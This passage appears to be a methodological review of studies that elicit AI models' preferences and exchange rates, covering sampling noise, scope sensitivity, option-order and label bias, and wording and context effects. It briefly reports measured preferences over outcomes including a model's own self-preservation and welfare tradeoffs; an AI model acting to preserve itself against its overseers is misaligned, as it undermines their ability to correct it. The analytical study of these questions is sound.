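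Sampling noise could cause the dips, even if a model's true rates rise at every step. Ajayi and colleagues give an example of a curve that passes, with shares of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90%. If those were a model's true rates and each share were measured from 20 independent replies, the measured curve would, by a rough calculation, dip somewhere more than half the time.

But the replies were not independent. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so a model gives its most likely reply each time, and ten repeats of the same prompt will nearly always match. In effect, they asked each question twice, once in each option order, so most of the shares should be close to 0%, 50% or 100%. They also report that models usually committed firmly to one option. Most dips therefore probably occurred because the model really changed its answer when the text changed. But a curve can fail even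 if the answer changes in only one of the two orders, and a position bias could cause that without any change in how much the model values the outcome. The researchers define a resampling test that would show which dips are within noise, but they do not report its results.

The low temperature also weakens the trend test, which counts 20 replies as 20 pieces of evidence when there may be only two. For the R² of 0.932, the researchers fitted both a rising and a falling curve and kept whichever fitted better, so a model that preferred worse outcomes would also score well. They cite GLM-4.5 Base as an example of a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that is hard to reconcile with their trend test, which found rising curves in 87.4% of that model's cases.

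The held-out prediction test is better evidence that the steps matter. For each ladder, the researchers predicted the held-out 20% of choices with a logistic regression that used the step number and adjusted for how hard each comparison statement was to beat. They measured how often the regression gave a higher probability to a trial where the model chose the ladder statement than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 50%. The average score was 91.8%, against 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers. The step number improved prediction significantly for 95.1% of ladder and model combinations. This supports a general upward tendency, but a regression with a single slope can predict well even when neighbouring steps are out of order.

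Some dips could occur because a step up the ladder was not really an improvement. To check, the researchers had the models compare the steps of each ladder directly. The models picked the intended step 97.3% of the time on average, and the researchers conclude that ambiguous steps cannot explain the dips. That is convincing for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, which made mistakes in only 1.0% of direct comparisons. Six of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, so even if every mistake involved neighbours, it misjudged at most 3.5% of them, yet it dipped on at least 9.8% of steps. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, the same calculation gives up to 6.3% of neighbours misjudged and dips on as few as 3.3% of steps, so ambiguity could explain all of its dips.

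Using GPT-5.5 as the judge probably did not cause the incoherence. GPT-5.5 removed ladders whose order it found unclear, which should have made the remaining ones easier, and the GPT-5.4 models, from the same developer, did not score especially well. Claude Opus 4.6 may have benefited from being tested on ladders it wrote, though GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored nearly as well. The audit is weaker evidence that each step changed only one property, because only nine ladders clearly passed that test.

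The study shows that models usually prefer better outcomes, but that some, including GPT-5.4, contradict their own direct comparisons. It does not show how large the contradictions are, because it counts one reversed answer the same as a complete collapse in the curve.

### Responses to quantity

The ladders also leave out quantity, which exchange rates depend on. Ajayi and colleagues excluded outcomes that could vary only in number, including 17 sums of money from $1 to $100 million. The ladders therefore don't test whether a model values 1,000 lives more than 10, which economists call scope sensitivity.

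In Alexander and Kling's study, one policy included everything in another and more, so it should have been worth at least as much. They found one violation across six models, within sampling error. They also compared cleaning the household's local watershed with cleaning the whole study region, which includes the watershed and is about 25 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra passed every comparison that could be scored, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower price on the larger region in five of eight. In one case, Sonnet 4.5's price was $919 a year for the region and $1,620 for the local watershed alone.

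A model can pass a scope test while responding only slightly to scale. Sonnet 5's price for a one-level improvement in water quality was $1,155 for the local watershed and $1,463 for the region, about 27% more for 25 times the area. This small increase is not clearly a mistake, because a household may care mostly about nearby rivers.

Fitted utilities can be similarly insensitive to amounts. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B had a utility of 2.27 for saving 2 humans and 2.91 for saving 60. Saving more people correctly has the higher utility, but under the logarithmic curve used for exchange rates, these values imply a slope of only 0.19, so small shifts in utility would change the model's exchange rates a great deal.

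A model's answers can also rise more steeply with an amount when it sees other amounts for comparison. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate from −50 to +50 how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They modelled each rating as proportional to the amount raised to a power, so a power of 1 means that doubling the money doubles the rating. When models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the power ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across nine models. The two models that also rated all the sums together in one prompt had powers of 0.87 to 0.98. For those two, a 60-fold increase in the amount roughly doubled the rating in separate prompts but multiplied it by at least 35 when the sums appeared together.

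This may help explain the shallow slopes in fitted utilities. Most questions in the *Utility Engineering* procedure compare a quantity of one good with something unrelated, so 10 lives and 1,000 lives rarely appear side by side. But Marks and Vollberg measured ratings, and their models' choices between money options mostly followed expected value, the average payoff of a gamble. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value was higher than the alternative's and at most 10% of the time when it was lower.

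Choices over money may be orderly because the model can calculate the answer. In the risk benchmark, a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens has an expected value of 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure amount between 9 and 10 tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models give more stable answers because they are more likely to work out the expected value. A model can't use a similar calculation to find how many lives in one country are worth one life in another, so orderly choices about gambles are weak evidence that its choices about lives will be orderly.

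Even for money, the indifference point can shift relative to expected value as the stakes grow. When the same researchers raised the gamble's expected value from $10 to $10 million, the sure amount that Claude Sonnet 5 would accept in its place went from about 10% below expected value to 24% below. GPT-5.6 Sol's discount rose from zero to about 8%. Each gamble had an indifference point, but the discount measured at $10 would have been a poor predictor of the discount at $10 million.

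## Option order and option labels

A model's choice can depend on an option's position in the list as well as its content. Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, told GPT-4o mini about a son who builds Lego castles from the instructions and a daughter who designs Lego gardens, and asked it to pick the smarter child. The model chose whichever child was listed first in the answer options, so a test that used only one order could have been mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

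Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its position in the list. Label bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its label, such as the letter A or the word "yes". Most elicitations always put option A first, which makes a bias toward the first option indistinguishable from a bias toward the letter A.

### Bias as a term in the choice model

Position bias adds one number to the logistic choice model. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so an even chance has log-odds of 0. If B is the bias toward the first option, then

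log-odds of picking the first option = U(first) − U(second) + B

Suppose a model prefers x to y by 1 in log-odds, and B, its bias toward the first option, is 3. When x comes first, its log-odds are 1 + 3 = 4, and it wins 98.2% of the time. When x comes second, the log-odds of picking y are −1 + 3 = 2, so x wins 11.9% of the time. Without the bias, x would win 73.1% of the time in either position.

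Counterbalancing means asking the question in both orders and combining the answers, and the result depends on how the researcher combines them. Averaging the two shares gives 55%, which implies a utility difference of about 0.2. Averaging the two log-odds, 4 and −2, gives the true difference of 1. The table shows the results for other differences when B is 3.

| True difference | Share when first | Share when second | Average share | Difference the average implies |
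|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 26.9% | 63.1% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.5% | 1.86 |

The preferred option still has an average share above 50% in every row, and larger differences still look larger. Counterbalancing can therefore preserve the ranking while shrinking the measured differences.

Averaging the two orders distorts some tradeoff measures more than others. An indifference point is unaffected if the bias is the same at every amount, because when the true difference is zero, the two orders give 95.3% and 4.7%, which average to exactly 50%. A ratio of utilities does change. If two outcomes are really 4 and 2 above "no change", their ratio is 2, but the averaged shares would put them at 1.86 and 0.54, a ratio of about 3.5. Exchange rates from fitted curves fall between these two cases. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would leave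 them unchanged, but averaging shrinks small gaps by a larger factor than large ones.

Asking in only one order is worse, because the bias then moves the indifference point. In the river-tax study by Alexander and Kling, where No always came before Yes, a bias of B toward the first option would lower the estimated price from α/β to (α − B)/β. A bias toward the second option (negative B) would raise it.

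Pooling replies across both orders can also distort comparisons between models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models express more confident preferences, but they measured confidence on pooled replies. They also found that order effects become rarer as models grow, which would raise pooled confidence even if the underlying preferences stayed the same. Wang and colleagues removed the position term before measuring preference strength and still found that strength rises with capability, so pooling doesn't fully explain the trend.

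Averaging the log-odds fails when the model picks the same option every time in one of the orders, because the log-odds are then infinite. With ten replies in each order, the model in the example would have about an 83% chance of picking x all ten times when x came first. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the position term together with the utilities, using every pair at once. This works well if the bias is similar across questions, since a single term can't represent a bias that changes from one pair to the next.

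Differences in position bias between models can also look like differences in taste. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which older models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, in both orders. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones about 20 percentage points less often than the other models chose Llama's, which could be mistaken for a dislike of its own text. Position decided 72% of these items for Llama, against an average of 26% for the other models, and this pulled Llama's share closer to 50%. Among the items that each model decided the same way in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 2 points more often than the others did. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modelling the pull toward 50% rather than discarding the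 affected items.

Unreadable replies pull shares toward 50% in the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counted each unreadable reply as half a vote for each option. If a fifth of a model's replies were unreadable and it picked x in 90% of the rest, its recorded share for x would be 82%, and the log-odds would fall from 2.2 to 1.5.

### How large the bias is

The example's bias of 3 is large but within the range researchers have measured. Wang and colleagues estimated a position term for each of their 20 models on two sets of choices, one between questions to answer (mostly from Quora) and one between professional tasks. They reported it in Elo points, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten. A bias of 3 is about 521 points, and three models exceeded that on the professional tasks. The table converts some of the estimates into the chance that a model picks the first of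 two options it values equally.

| Model | Questions to answer | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | over 99% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

For 11 of the 20 models, the estimated position bias pointed in opposite directions on the two sets of tasks, though several of those estimates were too close to zero to establish a direction. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias on one set of tasks and subtract it from the results on all others.

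Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases, averaging 94 points on the questions and 101 on the professional tasks, while the others averaged 230 and 417. Averaging the shares preserves more than 90% of a small utility difference when the bias is 94 or 101 points, about 66% when it is 230, and about 31% when it is 417. Counterbalancing by simple averages may therefore be good enough for many reasoning models but misleading for models that answer immediately.

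Order effects look much smaller in other recent measurements. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), models judged pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The first answer's win rate was within half a percentage point of 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 1.5 points away for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 19 points away for the small Qwen 3 8B. In *PerSo* (2026), which tested models' judgements about persuasion, 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three leaned toward the second.

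A first-choice rate close to 50% is only weak evidence that a model ignores position. According to *Bits or permutations* (2026), when every option appears equally often in every position, the overall tilt toward one position equals the share of questions whose answer changes with the order, multiplied by how one-sided those changes are. A model can therefore change many of its answers when the order changes and still show no tilt, because changes in different directions cancel out.

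Showing a model each pair in both orders reveals when order changes its choice. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this with a specialised decision model while replicating political science studies. The choice reversed in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the model leaned toward the statement shown second, but in the other it had almost no lean. Scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.982, so the reversals hardly affected the ranking.

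Agreement between orders can be much lower. Across the 27 runs where Żatuchin could track position, option order decided the answer to a median of 40% of items, with a range of 8% to 84%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where models compared summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. The fitted position bias was −2.35 for Haiku, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If those figures are in log-odds, averaging Haiku's choice shares across the two orders would shrink a true difference of 1 to about 0.35.

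The bias can also go undetected on easy questions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, some with several reasoning settings, on 20 moral dilemmas. He had each model rate both courses of action on numerical scales, which gave a position on each dilemma from −1 to +1, and then asked it to choose. When a model's ratings clearly favored one action, changing the form of the question did not change its choice. When the ratings were nearly balanced, its choice varied with the form of the question, and the shift was consistently in one direction.

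He fitted this pattern with an offset m for the bias and a parameter s for how abruptly a model's choices switch as its ratings change. In the notation above, the utility difference is the rated position divided by s, and B is m divided by s. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off showed almost no bias, and this was probably real, since 17 of 18 dilemmas were close enough to its tie to reveal one. Gemini 3 Flash also looked nearly unbiased, but only three dilemmas were close to its tie, and its fitted bias was 0.4 in log-odds toward the first option and larger toward the word "no". A bias that seems negligible on an ordinary benchmark may matter a great deal when a researcher is looking for indifference points, because these are by definition ties.

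### Separating position from label

Researchers disagree about whether option labels or option positions bias models more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier experiments. A 2024 experiment moved the option letters between positions and found that the letters mattered more. Another found that 43 models kept choosing A even after the order of the options was randomised. Others report a bias toward the last option. *GYROval* concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is not, and recommends reordering the options as the only workable remedy for models that researchers can access only through a text interface.

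Most researchers reorder the options but keep the letters in place, so each option changes position and label together. This balances position bias and label bias, but it fails when the labels carry meaning. In a yes/no question, "yes" can't be attached to the other course of action without changing the question, so a bias toward the word remains even if the researcher balances the order.

Huang avoided this problem by asking both whether a model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed it, with "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the other half. A consistent model that approves should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91 toward "no" when "yes" came first, made up of −0.70 toward the word "no" and −0.21 toward the second position. Balancing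 the order would therefore have removed less than a quarter of the pull. Only 43% of the planned sets of matched questions for that model gave complete, readable answers, so the exact sizes are uncertain. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the word and position pulls were closer in size, at −0.40 and −0.33.

He then replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A/B and 1/2 and varied which answer each label stood for. The label pull was strongest for labels that resembled real yes/no words and close to zero for 1/2 in several Claude models. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no pull toward a word or position in the yes/no questions, but it still favoured whichever answer affirmed the proposition, with a pull of +0.42. Reordering options or changing labels doesn't remove that bias, because it depends on what the answer means.

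Labels can also matter on scales with several options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 opinion questions. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an answer in words instead of the number beside it. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of different countries.

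Mazeika and colleagues found high correlations between different sets of labels, which supports a stable ranking. But averaging over both orders can shrink the gaps under every set of labels, so agreement between the sets can't show that the gaps are the right size.

### Does "always A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret order effects as a way for a model to express indifference. A model that may answer only A or B can't say it has no preference, so it might default to one letter. In a sample of comparisons where the models had no clear favourite, GPT-4o often picked A in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked A in both orders, but it picked the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000 and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Averaging the two orders also made the utilities much better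 at predicting held-out choices, which the researchers call strong evidence for their interpretation.

nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous critic who had rerun the paper's code, proposed a different treatment in an online exchange with the first author. Instead of averaging, a researcher could fit one utility to an outcome when it appears as option A and another when it appears as option B. The exchange rate between the two would be the price of position. Because a model might favour A on one question and B on another, nostalgebraist suggested comparing the favoured slot with the other slot for each question. The first author replied that order effects represent indifference, as when a person with no preference always picks the first answer. nostalgebraist found this argument sensible and doubted that the proposal was a good idea, although the two continued to disagree about other parts of the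 study, including the phrase "who would otherwise die".

The proposal may be more useful than nostalgebraist thought. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4o starts to prefer the money to the car at $1,500 when the money comes first and at $6,000 when it comes second. If its utility for money is logarithmic and the bias is constant, the true indifference point is the geometric mean of the two, $3,000. Moving the money from second place to first has the same effect on the model's choice as multiplying the sum by four. If the model's replies hardly vary, averaging them over the two orders would give 50% at every sum between $1,500 and $6,000, so the averages couldn't locate the indifference point within that range.

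The width of the range depends on both the bias B and the slope a of the utility curve. The upper switching point is e^(2B/a) times the lower one. With a bias of 0.5, the ratio is about 7 at a slope of 0.5 and about 55 at a slope of 0.25.

Exact indifference also makes a range of this kind hard to explain. If the model were indifferent between the car and $2,000, and between the car and $5,000, it would have to be indifferent between $2,000 and $5,000 to be consistent, and it presumably is not. The better interpretation is that its preference is too weak to overcome the bias. Improved prediction after averaging fits both interpretations, because averaging removes the tilt toward one letter in either case.

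Huang's measurements are some evidence for weak preferences. In the most affected models, the pull of the answer word could outweigh a rated position of up to about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to +1, and a model that rates one course that much higher than another is not indifferent between them. But this pull was toward the words "yes" and "no", and it may be stronger than a pull toward an option's place in the order.

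Averaging over both option orders does little harm if a model is indifferent. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines how forced choices affect estimates of a person's values when the person can't decide. Random answers did not bias the estimated weights, while other tie-breaking rules did. A model that always picks the first option gives the same average as a coin flip when asked in both orders. Even with the distorting rules, choices based on the estimated weights lost at most 2.6% of the typical range of utility on average, so a method can recommend nearly the right options and still get the weights substantially wrong.

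Wang and colleagues treat order effects as a form of incoherence. They counted preference cycles on the raw choices, so position bias could create a cycle. When they excluded models with a bias of 200 points or more, the correlation between capability and cycles on professional tasks was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero with 13 models. They still prefer the results with every model included, because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. Mazeika and colleagues' method would mostly count order-driven choices as ties, so a model's coherence score depends partly on how the researcher interprets a model that always picks option A.

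A more direct test is to let the model reply that it is indifferent. Khan and colleagues did this and report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate. If averaging results across option orders already captured indifference, adding this option should have changed little. However, a model may also choose a middle option for other reasons, such as caution about a sensitive comparison.

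## Wording of the question and the surrounding task

When the wording of a question changes, and not just the order of its options, a researcher has to work out whether the model is still answering the same question. The term "prompt sensitivity" often covers three different changes, which have different implications for the size of a tradeoff.

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, as when "Which option do you prefer?" becomes "Which of these choices would you select?" If the answers shift, that counts against the measurement. Other rewordings seem equally minor but change the question's meaning, so a model with perfectly stable values could answer differently. A new deployment context keeps the same options but places the choice inside a larger task, such as writing a news article.

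One way to tell a paraphrase from a change of meaning is to ask whether a person with fixed values could reasonably answer the two versions differently. This test is harder to apply to changes in deployment context, because it isn't obvious whose values the answer should express.

### Rewordings that change the question

Mazeika and colleagues estimated how language models value lives using options in which a number of people from a country are "saved from terminal illness". One version adds that these people "would otherwise die". The first author explained online that the researchers added the phrase to check whether differences in health care between countries were confounding the answers.

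The worry is reasonable. For example, a model might take "saved" to mean that a sick person recovered, and assume that half of sick people in country A would have recovered anyway but only a tenth in country B (these figures are invented). Each reported recovery would then mean an average of 0.5 extra survivors in A and 0.9 in B. A model that valued every life equally would treat 1.8 recoveries in A as equal to one in B, and a researcher could mistake this for a preference between nationalities. The added phrase rules out that interpretation of "saved".

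The first author said the magnitudes were "quite robust" to the phrase. This is some evidence that models weren't making assumptions about health care, but the first author gave no figures, and a small shift in utility can change an exchange rate considerably.

The pseudonymous critic who had rerun the code objected more broadly that each option is a piece of news that carries information about the rest of the world. If someone survives malaria, the surprising part in Nigeria is that they survived, while in the United States it is that they had malaria at all, which might even point to an outbreak. A person who valued both lives equally could therefore prefer the news from Nigeria. The first author replied that people die of terminal illnesses everywhere, so the actual question carried no such implication. The critic answered that malaria was only an exaggerated case of a general problem.

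They also disagreed about whether choosing one group means losing the other. The first author said that the prompts were not designed to make the two outcomes exclusive, but later said that the phrase "who would otherwise die" clearly implied that they were. The critic then asked whether the published figure used the phrase, since the released notebook that draws the figure loads the version without it, but the exchange ended without an answer.

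The malaria argument is weaker for an illness that is equally common everywhere. But the critic also tried a template that listed who would die under each option, and the gaps between countries narrowed considerably. This suggests that the models had not already interpreted the original question as a choice between two groups of patients, so some of the published rate probably reflects how they interpreted the question.

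A starker example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, replicated a study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, who had concluded that OpenAI's reasoning models were more willing than GPT-4o to sacrifice one person for five. Their prompt named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and instructed the model to answer yes or no. Himmelreich changed one feature at a time and collected 100 replies for each version. The table shows the share of yes replies.

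| Version of the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 14% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Dilemma described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

If a researcher counts any answer other than yes as unwillingness, GPT-4o requires saving more than five lives to justify giving up one when the question begins "Should I", but fewer than five when it begins "Is it morally permissible". The apparent difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models also disappears in the last two rows.

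Himmelreich treats "Should I" and "Is it morally permissible" as equivalent questions, but someone can consistently think an act is permissible and still not advise it. That could explain some results for a second dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge. GPT-4o mini answered yes to "Should I" 7% of the time and to "Is it morally permissible" 92% of the time. However, its replies are hard to interpret, because it also answered yes to a trolley prompt in which Himmelreich had swapped the meanings of yes and no.

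The distinction explains little of GPT-4o's shift on the lever, because GPT-4o rarely advised against pulling it. It said no in 17% of replies to the original prompt, and in 69% it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes the non-answers to safety training triggered by the request for advice. But the request can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o said yes every time to the version that describes the dilemma in full, which changes only the opening sentence and still asks for advice. The refusals seem to have required a prompt that both asked for advice and mentioned the dilemma without describing it.

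Himmelreich also ran the original prompt in two batches on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The model answered yes in 30% of 1,000 replies on 5 March 2026 and in 14% of 100 replies nine days later, a drop of more than four standard errors. He suspects that OpenAI changed something in the systems around the model. This drift doesn't explain the differences between the four versions in the table, because he collected those together, but a researcher who tested one wording in March and another in April could easily mistake it for a wording effect.

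### The same choice inside another task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* is the largest test of deployment context. Trhlik and colleagues had models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script (the text of a personal video), and in a neutral version with no surrounding task. The prompt gave the task before the options, and after them told the model to carry out the task and state its preference. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it chose A or B.

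The five models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each made 126,000 choices between countries and 122,500 between outcomes, so together they made more than 1.2 million.

In the country part, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as "vibes" or how cool the people are, and two, democracy and life expectancy, had factual answers. For each trait, the researchers tested whether two contexts led a model to favour different countries, using only choices that stayed the same when the option order was reversed. Preferences differed significantly between contexts in 37% of 300 tests, from 15 of 60 for the smaller Llama to 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

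Chance alone would make about 5% of such tests significant. To measure the effect of ordinary prompt changes, the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the context and task lines paraphrased, and again at five other sampling temperatures. The paraphrase made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), compared with 22 of 60 (37%) for changes of context on the same model. If the paraphrase had no effect, three or more of its 30 tests would still be significant about one time in five.

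A second test, which compared each country's rank, did detect a small effect of paraphrase. After correction for the number of tests, paraphrasing produced significant shifts in 8.9% of cases, compared with 35.6% between contexts. But the paraphrase changed the wording only slightly, for instance by replacing "writing" a Reddit post with "composing" one, and left the options unchanged. A looser paraphrase might have had a larger effect.

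The share of significant tests is a poor measure of effect size. When comparing countries' life expectancies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers in 6 of 10 pairs of contexts, but all six results came from one pair of countries, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are close. On the other 104 pairs of countries, it gave the same answer every time in all five contexts.

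A better measure of size is how far a model's ranking favours the Global North, the richer industrialised countries, over the Global South. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the seven northern countries from the average rank of the eight southern ones. A gap of 7.5 would mean that every northern country ranked above every southern one. The table gives Llama 3.3 70B's gap on the four matters of taste.

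| Context | Original wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Trhlik and colleagues point out that context moves the gap by 2.0 positions, while the paraphrase moves it by at most about 0.3. Nearly all of that difference comes from the vlog script. Without it, the contexts differ by at most 0.47 in the original wording, not much more than the paraphrase effect. Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned towards the Global South in the vlog script and towards the Global North in the neutral version, so the vlog effect is consistent. But the vlog script is one unusual context, and the other three writing tasks hardly moved this model's overall bias.

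For the second part, the researchers used 50 outcomes from or modelled on the *Utility Engineering* list, in six groups: human life, money, animals, AI agency, the model's self-preservation and world events. They asked about every pair 20 times in each context, half in each order, and fitted utilities separately for each context. The average correlation between rankings was 0.96, but pairs of contexts that included Reddit produced rank shifts 39% larger than the rest. For Claude, the Reddit context raised the ranks of outcomes in which the model owes money. The neutral version differed from the others more than any context except Reddit, which matters because earlier studies used something like it as their only condition.

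Outcomes involving animals changed rank most, with significant changes in 34% of comparisons between contexts, followed by human life at 24%. World events changed least, at 7%, probably because few other outcomes rank as low as nuclear war.

Rankings in the human life group had an average correlation of 0.71 between the two most different contexts for each model. The group consists of one death averted, or one healthy year of life added, in each of seven world regions. A model that cares about all regions equally would value the seven outcomes of each kind almost equally, so a small change in context could reorder them. This instability is evidence against the claim that models rank regions in a fixed order, but it doesn't show that a model's concern for human life changes with the task.

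Tiny differences can also reorder rankings when models write freely. In a smaller experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write essays, posts and scripts on 100 topics, then used classifiers to score the texts for emotion and personality. The order of the models changed from context to context on every trait, yet the typical score was only 0.3 percentage points away from that of a reference text.

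### How much of the 2.47 is noise

For the median pair, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. The factor was more than 5.45 for a quarter of pairs and more than 22 for a tenth. These rates are ratios of fitted utilities, not of quantities.

Because each estimate contains some error, the highest of five exceeds the lowest even when all five measure the same thing. The baseline for their ratio is therefore above 1. The table shows the ratio that sampling error alone would produce if the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale.

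| Standard error of each rate | Median ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 20% | 1.57 |
| 30% | 1.97 |
| 40% | 2.47 |

Running a single context five times and calculating the same ratio would measure this noise floor directly. Trhlik and colleagues report no such baseline for exchange rates, and their paraphrase and temperature checks cover only the country rankings. The study therefore does not show how far a paraphrase moves an exchange rate.

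The design allows a rough estimate of the noise. In each context, every outcome appears in 49 pairs with 20 replies each, or 980 replies. If the utilities run evenly from −3 to 3 and the combined spread of a pair is 1, each utility has a standard error of about 0.06 to 0.08. A rate between two outcomes that lie 1 to 2 units from "no change" would then have an error of 5% to 10%, and the noise floor would be about 1.1 to 1.25. Even if this estimate is off by half, sampling error is far too small to explain the 2.47 for such pairs. It could explain much of the tail, where one of the outcomes is close to "no change".

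A check on one model supports this. The researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen3 30B without letting it reason, and the median factor fell to 1.36. Qwen's own figure with reasoning was 2.33; the 2.47 that the researchers use for comparison is the average for all five models. The 1.36 includes both sampling error and any effect of context, so error can't have contributed more than a factor of 1.36 when Qwen answered directly. If error were equally large with reasoning, removing it would bring 2.33 down to about 2.2. Variation in the rate between money and a human life hardly fell without reasoning, with a factor of 1.79 against a five-model figure of 1.89.

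The 2.47 has another problem besides sampling error. A ratio of utilities depends on where zero lies, and the researchers put it at "no change" in every context. If a context makes the status quo look worse, every rate in that context changes, even if the model's preferences among the other 49 outcomes stay the same. This may have happened with Mistral Small 4, which strongly disfavored the status quo in the Reddit context. One such shift affects more than a thousand pairs at once, so the number of pairs makes the evidence look broader than it is.

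The researchers also calculated rates against a fixed sum of money, which probably avoids some of the smallest denominators. The median factor was 1.92 for $1 million and 2.09 for $100 million. Across both sums, it was lowest for animals (1.58) and highest for world events (2.73), both against $1 million. For self-preservation, it was 2.17 against $1 million and 2.36 against $100 million. The overall medians are below 2.47 but well above any plausible noise floor. They can't show whether the model changed how it valued the outcome or how it valued the money.

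The 2.47 figure is also the wrong one for a researcher who plans to measure a rate in one context and apply it in another, because it compares the two most extreme of the five contexts. The study's typical factor between two contexts was 1.55, so deployment context does seem to shift these rates, but usually by about half rather than several times over. It is unclear how these shifts translate into lives. The 50 outcomes include only one death averted per region, never ten or a thousand, so they give no slope for calculating how many lives in one region balance one in another.

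### A changed preference or a changed guess

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 weighs outcomes differently in a school essay and in a Reddit post, the difference has at least two possible explanations. The task may change what the model prefers, or the preference may stay the same while the model works out what a pupil or a Reddit user would want the text to favour. Trhlik and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold whatever the cause.

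The study's design gives some support to the second explanation. In the task line, the researchers told the model to write the text and state which option "you prefer", and in a Reddit post or a vlog script "you" could easily be the person posting it. They note that the vlog script requires the model to speak as the user who will deliver it. They chose contexts over assigned personas to avoid telling the model to be someone else, but the vlog script comes close to doing that, and it produced the largest shift in the country rankings.

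Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values drifted little when logs of unrelated programming work came before the question. The contrast between the two experiments suggests that a task affects the choice only when the choice serves that task, as one would expect if the model were choosing what suits the text. The experiments used different models and measures, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

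Trhlik and colleagues lean towards the explanation that models absorb different values from different kinds of text during pretraining, and that a context brings out the matching set. They point out that the effect appears in models from three countries and in two kinds of architecture. That doesn't rule out the other explanation, since developers everywhere also train models to give users what they ask for.

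Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, includes a section on tradeoffs between interventions meant to improve the model's welfare and the values it acquired in training. Trhlik and colleagues cite the card as early evidence that pairwise preferences shift substantially with who asks and how, but caution that it covers one family of models and a narrow welfare scenario.

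The asker's identity is not part of either outcome. If the model cared only about the outcomes, the asker should matter only as a hint about what will really happen, such as whether anyone will act on the answer. Answers could also change with the asker because the model adjusts them to its audience, or because it believes one asker and not another. Whatever the reason, a welfare tradeoff measured with one asker may not hold with another. These tradeoffs concern the model's own circumstances, where claims about its goals are most sensitive.

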